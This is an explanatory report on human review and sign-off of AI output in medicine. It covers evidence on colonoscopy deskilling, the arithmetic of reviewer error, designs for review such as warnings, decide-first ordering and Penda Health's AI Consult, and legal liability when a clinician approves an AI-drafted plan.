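The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

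Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, saw their detection rate without AI fall from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the patients and doctors. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

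There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains all of this. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also questions whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they might only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. It was also unclear whether patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI after the software arrived.

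Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* reports a detection rate of 25.3 per cent with the AI switched on, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. This drop is hard to explain by lost skill alone. It is small enough to be chance, but something besides the software may have changed at the centres.

Some critics accept the finding but dispute what it means. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, distinguish automation bias, a failure of judgment in the moment, from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool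 fails. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Replying in the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

Later results are more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) tracked detection rates for three years at a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. It compares 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients before the centre introduced AI improved even when working without it, and the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal but notes that the study covered one centre, left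 out beginners and had developers of the software on its team.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as those using it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but the study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. If the letter is right, a doctor's detection rate could stay the same while their examinations became less useful.

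*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a prospective trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The seven inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before using AI and 39.5 per cent while using it. After they stopped, the rate was 36.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjustment for other factors. The software helped these doctors while they used it, without teaching them much or making them worse afterwards.

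Loss of skill is therefore plausible in colonoscopy but not established. It matters for sign-off because the doctor has to find what the software failed to highlight, and the detection rate without AI roughly measures that ability. None of these studies concerns language models, so they don't show whether a family doctor who lets software list the causes of anaemia for five years would lose the habit of asking about bleeding or learn the list by heart.

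### The arithmetic of review

Even a skilled reviewer adds some errors. Whether approval leaves fewer mistakes than it found depends on three rates: the AI's error rate (e), the reviewer's catch rate (c), and the false override rate (o), meaning the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. The share of outputs that are wrong after review is

**e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o**

The part before the plus sign represents the AI errors that the reviewer misses, and the part after it the errors that the reviewer introduces.

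Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and gets 5 per cent wrong, while the reviewer catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct outputs. These numbers are invented for illustration. The AI makes 50 errors, of which the reviewer catches 20 and misses 30. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 19 of the 950 correct outputs. After review, 49 outputs are wrong instead of 50.

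The table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the AI, again with illustrative numbers:

| AI error rate | Errors before review | Missed | Introduced | Errors after review | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 18 | 78 | 18% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 | 38% |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | about 20 | about 32 | 98% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | about 20 | about 26 | Impossible |

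Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than they introduce. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 1 per cent are wrong. A reviewer who caught all ten errors but wrongly changed 2 per cent of the correct answers would introduce about twenty new errors. The same reviewer can make a mediocre program safer and a very good one less safe, because the better program leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that the reviewer might change.

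The true false override rate may be higher or lower than 2 per cent, and it probably varies by task. A reviewer who only checks that a prescription renewal matches the record has little opportunity to introduce an error. A reviewer has more opportunity in open-ended diagnosis, and the physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses made more of them worse than they improved.

Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, reports similar results from wider research. When AI alone outperformed people, having a person double-check its work significantly reduced performance. One explanation is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override automated advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The magazine reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The same reviewer can approve wrong outputs and reject right ones, so this finding need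 not contradict the mammogram study, in which experts accepted too much. Measuring a reviewer's average level of trust will not reveal either mistake.

The three rates may also affect each other. A doctor who has approved 200 good drafts in a row has less reason to suspect the next one, so the catch rate could fall as the software improves. The false override rate could fall too, if the doctor learns to leave good drafts alone. The table holds both constant, so it cannot predict what would happen if a hospital installed a better model.

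The formula's biggest simplification is that it counts every error equally. At an AI error rate of 1 per cent, the illustrative reviewer removes four errors and introduces about twenty. If each of the four would have left bleeding from a bowel cancer uninvestigated, and each of the twenty leads to an unnecessary blood test, patients are much better off with the review. Review reduces total harm in this example if the errors it removes are, on average, at least five times as harmful as those it adds.

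Accounting for severity can also make review look worse. At 5 per cent, the reviewer removes 20 errors and introduces 19, leaving one fewer error overall. But if most of the 20 were misdescribed symptoms that would not have changed anyone's care, and one of the 19 was a cancelled referral for a patient with cancer, the review did more harm than good. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its clinicians catch as well as how many. It also has to decide how to weigh different harms, such as how many needless colonoscopies are worth one cancer found early.

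## Which forms of review catch more errors?

The same doctor may catch more or fewer errors depending on what the software shows, when it shows it, and what the doctor must do before approving the output. Researchers have mostly compared these arrangements on written cases. The only language-model design tried on thousands of real patients has the clinician decide first and the software then check for mistakes.

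### Warning signals beside the AI's answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026, tested whether warnings could make doctors more selective about AI advice. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation on each of six written cases. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. To set realistic expectations, the researchers also showed the treatment group ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. This group saw a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour for each recommendation as well, based on the average from three language models of different families.

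The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered scores by an adjusted 14 points in the team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, and the abstract does not give separate figures for wrong and correct advice. If scores stayed the same on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the three faulty ones was about 15 points. It was smaller if the lights also led physicians to accept sound advice they would otherwise have ignored, and larger if the lights put some of them off sound advice. A hospital needs both figures, because a signal that helps physicians catch more errors can also lead them to override more correct advice.

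The treatment group received both cues together, so the trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure helped. The traffic light is in effect a second opinion from three more programs. These programs may be better at detecting an error that a researcher has inserted than one that language models tend to share. If all three miss an error, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer.

### Deciding before or after seeing the AI's answer

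The trial by Everett and colleagues, which had physicians and an AI compare opinions, also tested whether the physician or the AI should give an opinion first. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. Of these, 27 saw the AI's possible diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as UpToDate or Google, then pasted their answers into the program and decided whether to revise them.

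Physicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's output before answering and 82 per cent when they answered first and consulted it afterwards. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the trial had the statistical power to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Among those who answered first, scores on these items rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

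Anchoring, the pull of a first opinion on later ones, was clearest in the AI. In the 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received them beforehand, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first. The physician's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it had explicit instructions to disregard them. When the AI repeats the physician's diagnoses, it is of little use as a check on them.

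GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent and the researchers did not plant errors, so physicians usually did better by accepting its answers. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care physicians 12 skin disease cases each, with AI suggestions that were right about 79 per cent of the time. In a separate analysis of the cases where the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion first did worse than those who had already given their own answer. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred most when a language model's explanation came first.

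The two studies are compatible. Seeing the software's answer first helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong, so which order gives the best average score depends on how good the software is. A hospital that relies on sign-off to stop the software's errors should give more weight to the cases where the software is wrong. That favours having the doctor decide first, even if the average score is somewhat lower. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a similar proposal, in which the user must enter a possible diagnosis before the AI suggests others.

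### Software that checks the clinician's decision

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool reverses the usual sign-off by having GPT-4o review the clinician's work. The model checks each part of the electronic record, including the notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines, when the clinician moves on from it. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave their decision unchanged.

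One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given an AI decision support tool to about half the clinicians. Independent physicians who did not know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits.

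| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, diagnostic and treatment errors fell by so little that the drop could have been chance. At first, clinicians with the tool ended 35 to 40 per cent of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as clinicians whose alerts the software logged but did not show. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts, and the share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from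 45 to 35 per cent.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the written record, which the tool prompted clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Raters still found a diagnostic error in about 21 per cent of visits where the final signal for diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 34 per cent where the signal for treatment was green. Raters often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, so some of these may have been differences of opinion.

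*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Experts rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly. With so few treatment failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit to patients.

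An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought only 28 per cent of these decisions were justified. Agweyu and colleagues had added no incentives to use the tool. Since nearly all the advice was sound, the main problem was probably that clinicians ignored good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

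### Do explanations help doctors reject wrong advice?

The Cures Act exclusion is based on the assumption that doctors can better judge a recommendation when they can see the basis for it. A 2023 *JAMA* study was an early test of that idea. In it, 457 clinicians used AI to help diagnose acute respiratory failure in written cases. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports that systematically biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. With explanations added, the fall was 9.1 points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias.

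Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a more favourable result. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with no AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats:

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
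|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the top diagnosis | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify errors. Their figures on wrong advice do not support this well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost none. Part of the step-by-step format's advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often in that format. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

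The results for ranked lists raise doubts about FDA's preference for offering options. Radiologists who saw five diagnoses were the most likely to adopt the top one when it was wrong. The top diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases, so the finding needs to be replicated, but it suggests that a list alone does not make radiologists consider the alternatives.

Other recent results also give explanations little credit:

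- In the dermatology experiment, primary care physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 per cent with the AI's prediction alone and 17.7 per cent with a language model's explanation, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The difference was not significant.
- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding an explanation of the AI's prediction brought it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.
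- *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* is the closest to the anaemia case. AI-generated lists helped less experienced physicians, but biased answers removed much of the benefit, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

Xu and colleagues describe experienced physicians as resilient to wrong advice, even when it comes with an explanation. Without AI, however, the physicians' first answer was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed. The physicians might have been less resilient on cases they could normally diagnose.

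A doctor who reads an AI's explanation of its answer mostly learns why the answer might be right. A specific warning, such as one that the latest kidney test is four years old, may help more in catching an error.

### Written reasons, second readers, test errors and workload limits

*Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* suggests that software could require a clinician's acknowledgment before any further action. In Penda's first month, clinicians had to acknowledge red alerts but still left many unresolved, which shows that a click is not enough. Writing a reason takes more thought, but no published trial appears to have tested whether it helps doctors catch AI errors at sign-off. Software could ask for a reason whenever the doctor and the AI disagree, whichever answer the doctor chooses, so that approval is not the easier choice.

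The second reader can be software or a person. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes a simulation in which doctors first decide whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, then see the AI's annotation and say whether they would order a CT scan. The simulation measures what doctors intend to order, not patient outcomes. In Sweden's MASAI trial, the standard arrangement was for two radiologists to read each scan, but there seems to be no comparable trial of two people reviewing a language model's output.

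A second human reviewer could add errors, depending on who has the final word. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and two reviewers, who make their mistakes independently, each catch 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly override 2 per cent of the correct outputs. If either reviewer can change an output alone, about 56 outputs are wrong after review. If both must agree on a change, about 42 are wrong. In practice, two doctors with similar training may miss the same errors, which would make the second reviewer less useful.

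Published results on planted test errors in routine care are hard to find. A hospital could run such a test by occasionally putting a draft with a known error into a doctor's queue, blocking it from reaching a patient and telling the doctor afterwards. It would need many such drafts to estimate one doctor's catch rate precisely. If a doctor catches 8 of 20 errors (40 per cent), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent. The test would also need some correct drafts, to detect doctors who catch errors by rejecting almost everything.

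Capping the number of outputs per reviewer is sensible after cases like Cigna's, but no good evidence supports a particular number. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent about 11 minutes per case, or five to six cases an hour. They were working out a full diagnosis, so a simple prescription renewal should take much less time. Hospitals could set a limit by measuring how the share of errors that reviewers catch changes with workload.

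### A review protocol for the anaemia referral

For the 60-year-old with anaemia, a hospital could combine the better-supported designs with a few untested ones. In the sequence below, the software drafts a diagnosis and a plan, which may include referral to a gastroenterologist. Nothing leaves the queue until the family doctor signs it off.

| Step | What the doctor sees or does | What the system records | Evidence |
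|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | Sees dated blood and kidney results, and a list of documents the software has not read | Documents the doctor opens | Proposed; consistent with FDA's advice to disclose missing data |
| 2. First opinion | Enters likely causes and an intended next step, before seeing the AI's answer | The entry and its time | Xu and colleagues, in an experiment with skin images |
| 3. AI opinion | Waits while the software drafts its answer without receiving the doctor's entry | The draft, model version and documents supplied | Everett and colleagues, who found that the AI often repeated physicians' answers |
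| 4. Comparison | Sees where the two opinions differ, with the relevant results and guideline passage | What the screen displayed | Tested on written cases as part of the system Everett and colleagues used |
| 5. Serious disagreement | Responds to a red alert by changing the plan or giving a one-sentence reason for keeping it | The response and reason | Alerts tested on real patients at Penda; written reasons only proposed |
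| 6. Sign-off | Approves, edits or rejects the draft, or requests more information | The final version and the doctor's name | Similar to g-AMIE's approval screen, tested with patient actors |
| 7. Later checks | Receives feedback from sampled referrals and occasional test errors | Catch rate and false overrides | Feedback was part of Penda's programme; test errors in routine care only proposed |

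Suppose the software treats an old kidney test as current, attributes the anaemia to kidney disease and drafts a plan with no referral. The doctor has already entered "iron deficiency, possible gut bleeding, refer". The comparison shows the disagreement and the date of the kidney test, so the doctor can reject the draft and note that the result is out of date. If the doctor had seen the draft first, kidney disease might have seemed a good enough explanation.

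The doctor can also be wrong. A doctor who has entered "poor diet, try iron tablets" would see that the software recommends a referral and the guideline advises one for patients of this age. The red alert then prompts the doctor to add the referral or explain why the patient does not need one, for example because a recent colonoscopy was normal. This step matters because doctors who commit to an opinion early may defend it against better advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, those who answered first scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps.

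The full sequence would be excessive for a routine letter, where sign-off and sampled checks may be enough. Even for a referral, nobody has measured how much time it would take or whether the steps work as well together as they do separately.

The protocol is least likely to catch the error caused by the unread letter about black stools. If the doctor has also overlooked bleeding, the comparison will not reveal the omission. Only the list of unread documents in the first step prompts the doctor to open the letter.

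## Who is responsible for a mistake a clinician signed off?

Suppose the family doctor signs off the draft that attributes the 60-year-old's anaemia to kidney disease, based on a four-year-old test, and includes no referral. Nine months later, a surgeon finds a bowel cancer that has grown in the meantime. The patient could sue the doctor, the hospital group that employs the doctor, the company that made the software, or all of them, though only the doctor's name is on the sign-off record.

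### The doctor

The claim against the doctor would be for negligence. In both the United States and Germany, patients have to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The duty is easy to show, because the doctor was treating the patient. Causation may be harder, since the defence could argue that the cancer had already spread by the day of the sign-off.

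A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that US courts have traditionally judged this by what physicians customarily do, and that some now ask what a reasonable physician would do. Either way, the court compares the doctor with other doctors, not with the software. If the guideline advises referral for everyone of this age with iron-deficiency anaemia, and the low iron stores were in the record, the doctor would struggle to defend the plan, even if the software drafted it.

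The sign-off log could help either side in a lawsuit. It proves that the doctor adopted the draft, so the doctor cannot say that the software acted alone. If it also shows that the doctor opened the kidney result and spent four minutes on the case, it is evidence of care, but the patient's lawyer could use a four-second review to argue that the doctor was careless.

### The hospital

An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong (vicarious liability). The hospital group or its insurer would therefore probably pay. But the patient still has to prove that the doctor was at fault, as *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) points out about English law. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, and the hospital may not be vicariously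 liable for their negligence.

The patient could also accuse the hospital of its own negligence. Perhaps it never trained staff on the software, gave doctors 200 drafts an hour to approve or ignored earlier reports of outdated test results. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review of AI in heart scanning, adds that a facility may share responsibility for harm caused by an algorithm it customises, which the review calls enterprise liability. In the anaemia case, the hospital's own data connection might have passed the kidney result to the software without its date. The patient could make this kind of claim without blaming the doctor, but would need internal documents to prove it.

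### The developer and the learned intermediary rule

The patient could sue the software company for negligence or under product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective products. American law distinguishes defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Treating an old test as current looks like a design defect, and the patient could argue that a safer design was easy because the program only had to check the test's date. The company might also have failed to warn users that the program ignored dates.

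The company may rely on the learned intermediary rule to limit its duty to warn patients. US courts developed the rule for prescription drugs, which patients can get only through a doctor. Under it, the maker must warn the doctor, who understands the risks and knows the patient, but need not warn the patient directly. Courts later applied the rule to medical devices that doctors prescribe or implant.

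If the rule covered the anaemia software, the company would not have had to tell the patient about the problem with dates, but it would still have had to warn the doctor adequately. "AI can make mistakes" is a much less informative warning than "this program does not check when a test was done". The patient would also have to show that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision, so the claim against the company could fail if the doctor testified that they never read warnings. The rule is generally no defence to a claim that the company designed the software badly. Courts have not settled whether it covers software that is not a device and that nobody prescribes.

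The distinction between reference and advice also matters here. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A US federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be more like a chart. A general page on anaemia resembles the encyclopedia, while a plan for one patient based on their results is closer to the chart.

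The maker of decision support that isn't regulated as a device also lacks a legal defence available to some device makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker.

### A screening program in Alabama

Published court decisions on software and medical error are rare, and none seems to concern a language model's advice that a clinician signed off. The closest is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, a wrongful-death case about an older kind of program that applied fixed rules to test results. Justia reproduces the Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 opinion.

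Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used HeartWise, a screening programme of up to 31 tests. Clinic staff took the measurements, and HeartWise's software classed each result as normal or abnormal. Its report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements as normal. His mother said a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. Less than three weeks after that appointment, Sampson died of an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before he died.

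The negligence claim against HeartWise failed. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes this to a licensing agreement that left final medical decisions to the doctors. The court used the agreement, which gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", to work out who had taken on which task. But the court also had other reasons. Sampson's widow had not alleged that HeartWise entered data wrongly or that its software's rules were inaccurate, and she had no evidence of either. Her own cardiology expert criticised the clinic for screening a 29-year-old with a programme designed for people in their fifties, and said he was not criticising HeartWise.

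The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for the accuracy of the rules. In the anaemia patient's case, the software applied a faulty rule about dates, so the patient would have an argument that Sampson's widow did not make.

The court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its marketing. The company argued that it sold a screening program and not a diagnostic one, but it had promised in its brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court found substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on what HeartWise said about the program. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, because they had never asked the lower court to dismiss those claims. The court did not decide whether anyone was at fault.

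### What "reference only" terms can move

A patient has not agreed to the software's terms of use, so a clause that makes the clinician solely responsible does not by itself stop the patient from suing the company. The clause can still serve as evidence, as the HeartWise licence did. If the company told users to check every answer and the clinician did not, the company will argue that the clinician's misuse caused the harm.

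The terms have a more direct effect between the company and its customers. Under an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses, so a hospital could show that it didn't cause an error and still have to pay the vendor's damages. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that these clauses are one target of the American Medical Association's new liability framework. English law lets a clinician who has to pay a patient seek a contribution from the software company, but Lawton and colleagues warn that the company may have excluded that right by contract.

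A large hospital group can refuse such terms or negotiate a higher price for accepting them, but a family doctor who signs up for a free chatbot can only accept them or not use it.

### The case for holding the clinician responsible

Holding the doctor responsible for the signed plan gives the patient one identifiable person to sue. The doctor had the authority to reject the draft, could question and examine the patient, and normally has malpractice insurance. The patient needs a medical expert to explain what a careful doctor would have done, but does not need to analyze the inner workings of a language model.

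Even Lawton and colleagues, who dislike the result, agree that a negligence claim against the clinician is more practical for the patient. They describe product liability claims as notoriously difficult and expensive, because the patient has to identify and prove the defect. A negligence claim needs less evidence, and the employer's vicarious liability ensures that someone can pay.

Responsibility also gives the doctor a reason to check. If the software company paid for every error in a signed draft, a busy doctor would lose little by approving drafts unread. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* similarly holds the developer liable for errors when an autonomous tool is used correctly, but holds the clinician liable when a tool only assists, because the clinician is "fully capable of independent assessment". Some doctors accept this responsibility. Curtis, a speaker on an American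 Medical Association panel covered by Medical Economics, said that physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but wanted the law to make developers disclose exactly what their tools can and cannot do.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an ethics paper, argues that a lawsuit harms clinicians professionally and personally, even if they rarely pay the damages themselves, as a defender might point out. It also objects that a developer has no incentive to improve the system beyond what is profitable if it cannot be held liable for wrong outputs and has no equivalent of a licensing board to answer to.

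### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Critics object more broadly that sign-off can make a person answer for a system they do not control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the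 operators made the accident worse, but argues that the coverage left out the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had tolerated faulty equipment for weeks.

Lawton and colleagues apply similar reasoning to British medicine. They argue that a clinician who can only accept or replace an AI's recommendation may become a "liability sink", taking on liability for the AI's mistakes as a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at an English hospital trust, declares in the paper that he could become one himself. In their example, a clinician using software that recommends starting insulin may not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make them doubt their own assessment. Yet under NHS guidance, a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for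 it.

They would prefer AI that predicts the results of different treatments, for the clinician and patient to discuss, over AI that recommends one. Clinicians should be more willing to accept liability for a decision they understand and control. This might help with insulin, where several choices are reasonable, but it would not have saved the anaemia patient, because a prediction that used the old kidney test would have been wrong too.

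How far these arguments excuse the doctor depends on what the doctor could have checked. The same missed cancer could come from quite different errors:

| What went wrong | Could the doctor have found it? | Who seems most responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The draft relied on the old kidney test and showed its date | Yes, in seconds | Doctor |
| The date was in the record but not on the approval screen | Yes, by opening the result | Doctor, and the company for the screen's design |
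| The hospital's data connection had replaced the test date with today's | Only by remembering or asking | Hospital |
| The software had not read the letter about black stools and did not say so | Only by searching the letters or asking the patient | Company or hospital, depending on who set it up; perhaps also the doctor |
| The software misses bleeding more often in one group of patients | Not from a single case | Company |

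The placements are judgments, not rulings, but they suggest that the crumple zone argument is much stronger towards the bottom of the table. The reactor operators could not look inside the tank. A doctor who sees a dated test result on the screen has no similar excuse, and one who could have asked about black stools has only a partial excuse. Holding the doctor responsible for an error that shows up only across thousands of patients serves little purpose, because no amount of care with one patient would have revealed it.

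In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than not when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If most competent doctors would have missed an error, a doctor who missed it may have met the standard of care. The patient would then lose the claim against the doctor and might still be unable to prove a defect in the software. In that case the patient could bear the loss, although critics worry that the clinician will absorb all the liability.

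### What mock jurors think of doctors who follow AI

Tobia and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge a doctor who follows or rejects AI advice. In March 2020, a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI advised either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in all four versions. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

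Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with new samples of US and German adults. They also gave it to German physicians, because German courts usually appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide whether a doctor met the standard of care. The table arranges the average ratings by the care the patient received:

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
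|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard care, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.07 |
| Standard care, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard care, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints one of the physicians' ratings as 60.07, but its other statistics imply about 6.07.)

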